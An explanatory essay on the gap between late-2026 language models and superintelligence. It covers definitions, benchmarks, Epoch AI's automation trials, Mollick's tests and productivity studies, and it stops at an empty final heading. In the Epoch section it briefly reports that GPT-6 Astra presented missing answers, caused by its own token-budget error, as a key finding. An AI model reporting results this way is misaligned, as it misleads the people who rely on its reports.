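# How Far Current Language Models Are from Superintelligence, and How to Describe the Gap

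## What are "current models" and "superintelligence", and what would a distance between them mean?

Superintelligence (ASI, for artificial superintelligence) is AI that far exceeds humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the strict sense, it also exceeds large groups of human experts. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower standard. It means AI that roughly matches a human across most cognitive tasks, and how demanding that is depends a good deal on which human is used for comparison. The strongest AI systems of late 2026 are large language models, programs that learn from text and produce text, together with the software around them. They do skilled work for people every day, but they are not superintelligent. It is hard to say how far short they fall, because "current model" can mean one neural network or a thousand copies of it working together, and because writers since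 the 1960s have set quite different standards for superintelligence.

### The model and what developers build around it

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is. To generate text, a program repeatedly picks one of these, adds it to the text, and runs the function again.

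Developers first train the network on an enormous body of human-made text, adjusting the parameters to reduce its prediction errors. They then train it on examples of following instructions and on tasks where a program or a person can score the result. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), reports that over the past year this later training has started to match and overtake the first stage in computing power. Developers then freeze the parameters. A model that spends Monday on a company's accounts has the same parameters on Tuesday, and whatever it worked out is lost unless something stores it as text and feeds it back in.

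A model usually gets tools, memory and repeated turns from a harness, the software around it. A model that works through a harness towards a goal, over many steps, is an agent. When someone asks a coding agent to fix a bug, for example, the harness passes the request to the model along with a list of available commands. The model outputs a command, such as one to open a file. The harness runs it, adds the file's contents to the text and calls the model again. This loop continues through edits and test runs until the output marks the job as finished or the budget runs out. The model only continues a text throughout, but the agent can fix the bug, which the bare model could not do because it has no way to open the file.

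Performance also rises when developers let a model spend more computing time reasoning in writing before it answers. A test result therefore reflects the model, the harness and the computing budget together, and the same model with unchanged weights can look weak or strong depending on the harness and budget.

A harness can also start hundreds of copies of a model, give each a piece of the job and have one of them assemble the results. Genewein and colleagues write that specialisation in today's AI collectives is often superficial, since the "specialists" tend to be one generalist model with different instructions, and that the gains often come from working in parallel. Working in parallel should help with a job that splits into parts, but much less with one long chain of reasoning. More copies do not make the individual model more intelligent, though an organisation of them might be much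 more capable than any member. A claim about how far "AI" is from some threshold can therefore concern the network, the agent or the whole team, and the distance can differ for each.

### From Good's machine to Bostrom's superintelligence

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The reference group, meaning the people the machine is compared with, is the cleverest individual in each activity, and the machine must surpass that person in every one. Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion".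 In a passage that Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, he added that such a machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough.

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires much less than his definition of ultraintelligence. For the explosion to start, a machine has to be better than people at designing machines, but not at diplomacy or poetry. A system could therefore fall well short of ultraintelligence and still set off the process Good cared about, which is one reason to be careful about taking comfort in the phrase "far from superintelligent".

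In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) guessed that a superintelligent machine would arrive in 1978, but allowed that people might have to settle for machines that were "merely fantastically useful". These would combine a modicum of intelligence with an immense memory. They would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, most of it uninspired by the standards of gifted humans, and would still almost certainly transform scientific research. Good thought it "odds on" that no limit would hold machine intelligence at that level. His description of these lesser machines is a reasonable forecast of the chatbots of the early 2020s, though it undersells the models of 2026.

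The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the word "superintelligence" into its present use. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) reserved it for an intellect that far outclasses even the most gifted people in "practically every field", and counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. "Practically every" is a little looser than Good's "all", but a system that proves hard theorems and handles delicate conversations badly still does not qualify. Bostrom also excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and a single brain is better at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

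By his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had broadened the concept to include groups. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, describes the three forms the book distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is strongest on work that divides into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence does intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, somewhat as humans do tasks that other animals cannot. An older transhumanist *FAQ* illustrates the difference between speed and quality with a dog's brain, which would not become equivalent to a human's however much it was sped up.

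These forms respond differently to more resources. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side finish only a bit sooner than one. Language models are already very fast (Genewein and colleagues mention taking in several books in seconds), and developers can copy them at will. Neither advantage helps with a task that every copy gets wrong in the same way. Bostrom thought, however, that each form could eventually build the others, so a lead in speed might become a lead in quality given enough time.

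Groups of machines also make it unclear what is being measured. Good wrote that if the machines communicated tightly enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several. Anyone who compares a team of a thousand agents with a single human expert is relying on such a definition and ought to state it.

### A bar made of experts

*From AGI to ASI* (June 2026, revised in November) uses AGI for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, which corresponds to the "Competent" level of an earlier five-level scale. Genewein and colleagues expect the first such system to be far above the median in many areas, because current models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general.

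Their standard for ASI is much higher. It requires superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. That rules out AlphaGo, which plays Go better than any person, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one domain. An ASI must also reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010. Even 20,000 people would put in 200,000 working years over that time, about the effort of a whole research field.

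The definition sets the human standard at 2010 because people with better tools and education can do more. Genewein and colleagues point out that humans with unlimited time and technology could meet any standard by first building an ASI and then letting it solve the task. Fixing the date and the duration rules this out. The definition also treats the group's performance as the best that people recruited from the entire population could achieve, whether as a large team or as one person. For a task like writing a great novel, where a committee of thousands would not help, the system still has to beat the best novelist.

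Bostrom said in 1998 that a corporation was not a superintelligence, whereas under DeepMind's definition a superintelligence has to outperform corporations. A system better than every individual scientist but worse than the scientific community would therefore meet Bostrom's definition but not DeepMind's. A system at human-expert level across a broad range of tasks, but above it in none, would lie between what Genewein and colleagues call AGI and ASI. They mention this case but do not pursue it. Such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, since no person is an expert in everything.

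Nobody can run this comparison, because there is no spare research field with 2010 equipment to compete against. That makes the bar close to useless for certifying that a system is superintelligent, except perhaps when the margin is enormous. The bar works much better for showing that a system is not superintelligent. If a system cannot reliably do what one competent person does in an ordinary week, we can conclude that it falls short without testing it against 20,000 experts.

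### One scale for every possible agent

All these definitions compare machines with people. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are also co-authors of *From AGI to ASI*, tried to define intelligence without that comparison. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turns that definition into a formula now known as the Legg-Hutter score.

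An environment here is anything in which an agent acts, observes and receives rewards. One of their examples is a game in which two coins go up and the player guesses how many heads will land, keeping the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. With biased coins it may not be, and an intelligent player notices after a while and switches. The score takes every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, works out how much reward the agent can expect in each, and adds up the results, with simpler environments counting for more:

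$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The agent is $\pi$, an environment is $\mu$, and $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much.

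Some weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments cannot count equally in a finite total. Legg and Hutter justify their weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits these numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 is the wrong answer on an intelligence test.

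The score ranks agents mostly as one would want. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and it can do nothing in the others. A crude program that records which actions brought reward, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it picks up simple patterns almost anywhere. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and always picks the action with the greatest expected reward. The score makes intelligence a continuum in the sense that every agent, from one that acts at random to AIXI, falls on a single line of real numbers, with no special mark at the human level. Genewein and colleagues argue that such a continuum lets them study the path from AGI to ASI without fixing exactly where either begins. They also warn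 that actual systems need not move along it evenly. A model's capability profile, its results listed ability by ability, may be jagged, with large differences between its strong and weak abilities when measured against human ones.

The score cannot be computed exactly for a real model. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general procedure can determine whether each of those will ever stop. $K$ is therefore not computable, and neither is the score. A practical test can only approximate it by sampling a finite number of environments. Legg and Veness worked on such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) and acknowledged that building one is not straightforward. AIXI is also a learning algorithm, so Genewein and colleagues argue that it should be compared with a language model's architecture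 and training method, judged over a lifetime of learning, rather than with the frozen network that training produces.

The weights are also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes tying intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection seems serious, because the weights affect how agents rank and the tasks people care about may not have short descriptions. The ranking of two agents can even depend on the reference machine, the abstract computer used to measure program length. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this but expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines. For readers who find "all computable tasks" too broad, Genewein and colleagues suggest restricting the list to tasks of human interest, but someone would then have to decide which tasks qualify.

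Legg and Hutter did not know where a human would fall on their scale, which is a serious problem for anyone hoping to use it to measure a distance. Much of the brain specialises in handling input from human senses, and they wondered whether some machine-learning algorithms might not be far behind humans. So the median adult and the army of experts, the two landmarks that define AGI and ASI, have no known positions on the scale. The score gives reason to think that such a scale exists and continues well past human level, but it provides no units for the gap.

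### Down from a ceiling, up from a floor

"Far from superintelligent" describes how far a system is below the bar for ASI, while "far from useless" describes how far it is above the point at which a person would do just as well without it. AIXI is higher than the bar for ASI, but no physical machine can reach it. A system can be far from both the ASI bar and uselessness, as are the machines Good described as a fallback, which would be fantastically useful but not superintelligent.

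A system can be useful without being superintelligent. Superintelligence applies to virtually every task, so a few persistent failures at ordinary work are enough to rule it out, even when a few real successes show that the system isn't useless. When one person lists AI's failures and another responds with its successes, they often don't disagree.

Current language models are far from superintelligent and far from useless, but so is a pocket calculator. The description is informative only if it specifies what "far" means. One failure shows that a system is not superintelligent, but it doesn't show how many other tasks the system would fail, how badly, or how long a fix would take. A large gap might also close sooner than a small one. Distance from uselessness and distance from superintelligence are measured in different units, because usefulness depends on price and on how much checking the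 work needs, while superintelligence depends on neither. "Halfway to superintelligence" therefore has no obvious meaning.

The size of a gap, even on a single test, depends on the reference group. In an invented example, a model answers 80 of 100 hard multiple-choice chemistry questions correctly. The median adult, mostly guessing among four options, gets 27. A working chemist gets 65, and a research institute with a month, a library and a laboratory gets 98. The model is 53 points ahead of the adult, 15 ahead of the chemist and 18 behind the institute. On this one test, it has passed DeepMind's bar for AGI, which is the median human. It remains at least 18 points short of the bar for ASI, since tens of thousands of experts with ten years to work would presumably do at least as well as the institute.

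## What can the strongest models do in late 2026, and where do they still fall short?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. The two companies' models have settled mathematical questions that people had worked on since the nineteenth century, but they still fall short of what Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, expects of its own staff. Each result depends on how much help the model had, how many attempts it got and who judged the work. Several of the most informative tests cover the immediate predecessors, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which are only about two months older.

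### Mathematics and science

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's family of models (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

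The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones, so nobody has to read the whole proof. People do have to confirm that the final theorem is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof makes no extra assumptions. The Lean community certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A version of 76,000 lines followed on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed that one too.

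The matrix multiplication result contradicted what many experts believed. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ operations by the schoolbook method. Decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. It is 9/4 (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). In October OpenAI published a faster method, which outside researchers have since re-proved. For very large tables, doubling n now multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with about 5.2 under the old record and 8 under the schoolbook method. The more surprising result came on 24 November, when OpenAI released an AI-generated proof, with the exponent formalised in Lean, that no method can achieve an exponent below 9/4.

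These two results are part of a wider pattern. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong user djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Among the top 300 problems, only a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples, which a computer can simply search for, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

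Some of the work consists of putting known proofs into a form that a computer can check. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, a task that had taken its agents 11 days in September. Mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the achievement was filling in every step. A proof can also be checked before people understand it. OpenAI has an AI-made proof about Yang-Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces between elementary particles. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the machine-checkable version, written in Lean, in November, while the company still withheld the 1,147-page written proof. Outsiders could then have good reason to believe the theorem without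 being able to study why it is true.

The strongest models now solve nearly all the problems in mathematics benchmarks. FrontierMath is a set of problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4.

On the Riemann hypothesis, the reference group is all mathematicians of the past 167 years. This is a strong form of narrow superhuman ability, though a mathematician and a model share the credit. Proof is probably also a favourable case, because Lean checks every step. A model can try thousands of routes and discard the failures, and developers can train on the results of the checks.

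The record in the natural sciences is good but less lopsided. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Laboratory work gives slower and messier feedback. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) reports that OpenAI had a laboratory test 322 proteins based on shapes that GPT-6.2 designed, and that 35 of them attached to their targets. That 11% hit rate is enough to give a biologist something to work with, but hit rates vary so much between targets that the number alone can't show whether the model is better or worse than a specialist.

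Terminal-Bench-Science tests whether a model can plan an investigation, carry it out on a computer and check its own work. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, against 24.7% for Fable 5, according to Anthropic results described by the software company Vellum. The standard errors are around four points, so the improvement is real, but Fable 5.1 still failed on nearly half the tasks.

### Software, with an engineer in charge

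The clearest cases of AI doing skilled work at scale are rewrites of large programs. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how he moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. With one engineer supervising Claude, the roughly 535,000 lines took 11 days. That is nearly 50,000 lines a day, too many for the engineer to have read every one. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. The engineer who led most of the work, with a team's support, put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

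Rewriting an existing program suits these models unusually well because the old program serves as a complete specification, which other programming tasks rarely have. An engineer can run the old and new versions side by side and send every difference back to the model.

Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) tests that ordinary work. Its ten tasks, which include getting billing right, calculating taxes and migrating customers, come from private code that companies licensed to the benchmark's makers. The solutions are not on the public internet, and an agent must pick up each company's conventions from the existing code. Eight pairings of a model with a harness each attempted every task eight times, for 640 scored runs. Fable 5.1, running in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, came first, resolving the task in 38.8% of its 80 runs. There are only ten tasks, and a different set might change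 that figure a good deal, but it is far lower than the rewrites would suggest.

The leading models also have different strengths. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led on math benchmarks but Fable 5.1 stayed ahead on software engineering (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). The newer pair of models seems to differ in a similar way. GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on it but call the model bad at software engineering (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*).

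They say Fable 5.2 is smart but expensive, and already not worth its price for many tasks. It costs $8 per million tokens (word fragments) read and $40 per million written. Mowshowitz thinks it is not appreciably better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but is better on hard, complex or long tasks.

### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Epoch AI has run the most direct test of whether a model could hold an office job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results. Epoch tested those two models and four others on real tasks from its own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top its general capabilities index.

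An October round of the same kind of test, on six models including the two predecessors, gives the fullest picture of what that standard involves. Its 11 tasks covered five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about the same context as a new hire, along with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt at each task with no human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

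In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch graded models' output against a rubric of what it would require of a human employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

The models did best on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and worst on tasks that called for judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. A careful researcher would suspect the set-up, but GPT-6 Astra presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the tested models could do. In another task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart so crammed with information that it failed to communicate,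 while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

Hong and colleagues insist that a score of 65% means the model failed the task. Epoch would have rejected every one of these outputs, or sent it back for revision, if a person had submitted it. Someone has to find out which third of the requirements the work misses, and for the pilot experiment that person has to know enough to distrust the headline result. The score also doesn't mean that the models are 65% of the way to automating the job, because they may have met the easier requirements.

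Two features of the design make the models look worse than they might in use. The models got no comments on their first drafts, as a new hire would. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops tasks once models master them will keep showing failures for as long as it has any tasks left. Neither feature explains the botched experiment, in which a model with a near-perfect score on research-level mathematics made an error of interpretation.

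### Freelance projects, workdays and robots

Epoch is one small organisation with high standards, but other tests of whole jobs support the same conclusion. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's, and count it as a success only if it is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a success rate of 15.8% for Fable 5, a predecessor of Fable 5.2. When the index was released eight months earlier, the best agent scored 2.5%.

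According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, Fable 5 worked on freelance projects using a machine with more than 30 professional applications and had up to 24 hours of computing time per project. A second agent played a demanding client and sent work back for revision. Even with this support, about five projects in six fell short of what a professional had delivered.

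Rates like this are low partly because one flaw can make a whole project fail. AutomationBench illustrates this. Zapier, a company that connects business applications, originally built it to help choose models for its own use (*Introducing AutomationBench*). The public version has 600 tasks, spread evenly over sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. An agent works across 47 simulated business tools, and a program then checks the state in which it left them. According to EvalScope's *AutomationBench* page, partial credit is the share of checks that pass, while the pass rate counts a task only if every check passes. The pass rate matters to a customer whose invoice went to the wrong address, even if the agent got everything else right. If an agent gets each check right 95% of the time, independently, it earns 95% partial credit on average however long the tasks are,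 but it completes only about 60% of tasks with ten checks and 36% of tasks with twenty.

Fable 5.2 does better in ORGWorld, which puts agents through simulated nine-hour workdays with changing responsibilities and company rules to follow. It completed 69.6% of the days, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Thirteen of the 18 models completed less than 20%. Even Fable 5.2's failure rate of about 30% would be unacceptable in an employee, and scores vary so much between models that it is misleading to describe the ability of "AI" in general.

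OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate a computer through the screen by clicking and typing. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. For a business that already checks the results, the time saved may matter more than the gain in accuracy. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*.

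Controlling a robot is further from what language models were trained on than proving theorems is. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested general-purpose models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Purpose-built systems are more dependable on narrow work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that a humanoid running the company's robotics models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Still, a model that can prove theorems and also control a simulated humanoid most of the time is more general than the word "chatbot" suggests.

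Few of these tests include human scores for comparison, but Epoch's work with the strategy video game Slay the Spire does. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty, six months after the best models had struggled to win at all. At the hardest setting it won 17% and the related GPT-6.1 Sol won 20%, while top human players win an estimated 85%. The models might have known the game from their training text, so the researchers also tried its 2026 sequel, where GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs at the hardest setting, against about 95% for top players. Results from the basic setting alone would overstate how close the model is to mastering the game.

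People get good at such games by playing them over and over. In July, Epoch AI tested whether models do the same by having them repeatedly play the board game Earthborne Rangers. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports little evidence that they learn from experience. Those were older models, but the newer ones also have frozen parameters.

### Mollick's trials of Fable 5.2

Benchmarks fix the task in advance and allow no help, but Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, used Fable 5.2 before its launch as a curious customer might. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. This sets a higher bar than DeepMind's definition, which uses the median human for comparison, but it covers a narrower range of tasks and, as Mollick points out, leaves out most actual jobs. He concludes that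 Fable 5.2 "almost" meets his definition, and calls the result "Jagged AGI" because the model still falls well behind people in some areas of many tasks.

Some trials needed no correction. Mollick asked Fable to turn his tiny USB keyboard, which has a knob and a few light-up keys, into a games console. As far as he could tell, no public instructions existed. Fable read the code of the two applications that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the knob, and wrote six games that worked on the first try.

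He then told Fable to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales representatives about park and water projects before they go out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. It also wrote a marketing plan and set prices. Mollick, who judges business plans for a living, would have been impressed to get this one from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. Fable estimated a 20% to 40% chance of success.

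Mollick stopped the trial at a demonstration, so it is evidence that Fable can plan a business but does not show whether Fable can run one all year. He worried that it would take customers' money without giving them something of quality, and some of the infrastructure the plan relied on did not exist yet. He suspects he could make a real attempt at the business with a few hours of human work a week, much more than 20 minutes a month.

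The literature course shows the lapses most clearly. Mollick asked Fable to recreate a notoriously hard class that W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941, with 6,000 pages of reading. He wanted the new version to be fun and to teach people about poetry. Fable built a website covering all 35 major works on Auden's list, with notes from Auden's published scholarship. Mollick thinks this would have taken months of human work. He checked the site himself and with other AI models and found no major errors.

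But the first version was an accurate, joyless fifteen-week course with tests. When Mollick asked for something beautiful, Fable produced a children's game about ringing bells. When he asked why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, it wrote confident readings without drawing on what Auden had said about them. Each problem took minutes to fix, but Fable detected none of them itself, even though it had set critic agents to check every word. Those agents presumably ran on the same model, so they would be little help in detecting faults of taste they shared with it.

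Mollick is unsure whether this reflects a difference in taste, his own failure to say what he wanted, or a weakness of the AI. For the poems, a weakness of the AI seems the best explanation, since anyone asked to rebuild Auden's course ought to wonder what Auden thought. For the bells, a human designer might well have needed a second round too.

He also asked Fable to find an unsolved empirical problem in entrepreneurship research and work on it. Mowshowitz describes the result as "actually interesting and useful" original research. That is one reader's opinion, well short of acceptance by other researchers in the field. In all of these trials, one person chose the tasks and judged the results, and no human expert attempted the same tasks for comparison. The trials are good evidence of what the model can do at its best with an attentive user, but weak evidence of how often it does so.

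An attentive user makes a great difference to what the strongest models can do. In *The Overhang*, Mollick (2026) wrote that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 could reliably do weeks of human work "when properly guided and harnessed". One of his examples was a 3D reconstruction of the novelist Umberto Eco's library, for which Fable 5.1 read book spines frame by frame from videos. It placed about 5,000 books and marked each one as certain, a guess or unknown. A model can evidently keep track of its uncertainty when reading book spines, but this seems to be harder when it judges whether a website is dull.

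### From more code to more software

If the models do weeks of work for an attentive user, more work should be getting finished. Two 2026 studies of programmers looked for this increase, but both predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests per developer did double. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it goes in. The share of changes that the firm later reverted did not rise, which is evidence that the extra code was not junk, though not conclusive, since a team reverts only the mistakes it notices. Part of the doubling may also come from developers splitting one change into two to meet the target.

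The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan reports their findings in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

Simple arithmetic accounts for much of the shrinkage. Writing code is only part of producing a release. People also decide what to build, review the changes, test them, fix what breaks and agree on when to ship. If writing code takes a fraction $f$ of the total time and AI makes that part $s$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by

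$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

An increase of 180% means that $s$ is 2.8. The formula then gives a gain of 30% if writing code makes up about 36% of the work. Even instantaneous coding would then raise releases by only 56%, because the other 64% of the work would take as long as before. These shares are illustrative, since 180% is the top of the range that the economists found and teams divide their time differently. In practice, the other steps may get slower, because the same reviewers would have more changes to review.

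Some of the gain that seems lost may still be reaching users, because each release may now contain more improvements, which a count of releases would miss. On the other hand, now that code takes less effort to write, programmers may be writing things they would previously have skipped, such as experiments and minor features that nobody asked for. The flat downloads fit the second explanation better, but they also reflect the limited time people have to try new software, which no programming tool can change.

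A 30% rise in finished releases is a large effect for any tool, and enough to refute the claim that the models are useless. Firms could raise it further by having models do the review as well, but they would then rely on a model to judge whether a result makes sense. GPT-6 Astra failed at this when it mistook its own set-up error for a discovery.

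## Do the failures show that superintelligence is far off, or the successes that it is near?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, concludes from their failures that they are not heading towards general intelligence. Noah Smith, who writes about economics, argues that superintelligence is already here because the models do some things better than anyone. Neither conclusion follows from the results alone. A failure shows that a model is not superintelligent today, but not how long superintelligence will take, and a superhuman ability can be as narrow as a chess computer's. To conclude that superintelligence is far off or near, each side needs a further premise about how abilities depend on one another, and most of the disagreement is about that premise.

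### The missing-faculty argument

The most serious case for a long distance names something that human minds have and language models lack. It goes roughly like this:

1. A superintelligence must have a certain faculty, such as the ability to keep learning from experience or to learn from little data.
2. Current language models do not have it.
3. Larger models, more training and better software around the models will not supply it.
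4. So superintelligence has to wait for a new idea, and nobody knows when that will come.

Critics disagree about which faculty language models lack. Marcus says it is a world model, an internal picture of how things are and how they change. In December 2025 he called language models a "dress rehearsal" for AGI, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). Ben Goertzel and Joscha Bach were among the researchers who made "AGI" a rallying cry decades ago. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), Goertzel says the models lack a creative spark, and Bach objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet.

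The lack of durable learning is probably the best candidate for a failure that shows superintelligence is far off. Developers freeze a model's parameters after training, and GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage under a 2025 definition of AGI that Marcus helped to write. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, accepts that the parameters are frozen but disputes the conclusion. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), he said that what matters is whether the whole system learns and adapts as one would expect. He called it a detail whether memory sits in the parameters or in a scratchpad, a file where the model writes notes for itself. Two years earlier, people had thought that models would need to hold enormous amounts of text in view at once, but using notes and keeping less text in view turned out to go "unreasonably far".

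Brockman has a point, but notes only store what someone can put into words. A note can record that a client closes its books on the 25th, but it doesn't help much with telling a dull website from a good one, because people who can do that have usually learned it from hundreds of examples and couldn't write it down. That may be why Epoch AI found so little improvement when it had models play the same board game repeatedly. Notes also become outdated. Brockman mentions that OpenAI spent much of the year writing "skills", instructions that show its models how to do things at the company, and that a number of these now make GPT-6 Astra perform worse. The new model finds better methods than the ones in the files.

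Developers can also train the next model on what the last one did. This learning lasts, but it happens every few months in a data centre rather than from day to day on the job. Language models can therefore learn, but a model cannot yet spend a few weeks in one job and pick up the unwritten skill that a new employee would have by then. This limitation rules out a good deal of ordinary work, and by itself it is enough to show that current models are not superintelligent.

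Data efficiency is a weaker candidate. Bach describes a system more compact than a person that has read far less and still reasons much better. This is an attractive ideal, but no definition of superintelligence from Good's to DeepMind's requires it. A machine that had to read the whole internet and then outperformed entire research fields would qualify. Needing a lot of data is a handicap only where data are scarce. Developers can generate unlimited practice problems in mathematics and have a program check the answers, but they can't do this for a disease with forty known patients. The programmer George Hotz makes the same comparison with the brain but draws the opposite conclusion, that models must have a great deal of room to improve because the brain manages with so little data (geohot (2026), in *AI is Now Smarter than Me*).

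### Which predicted limits held?

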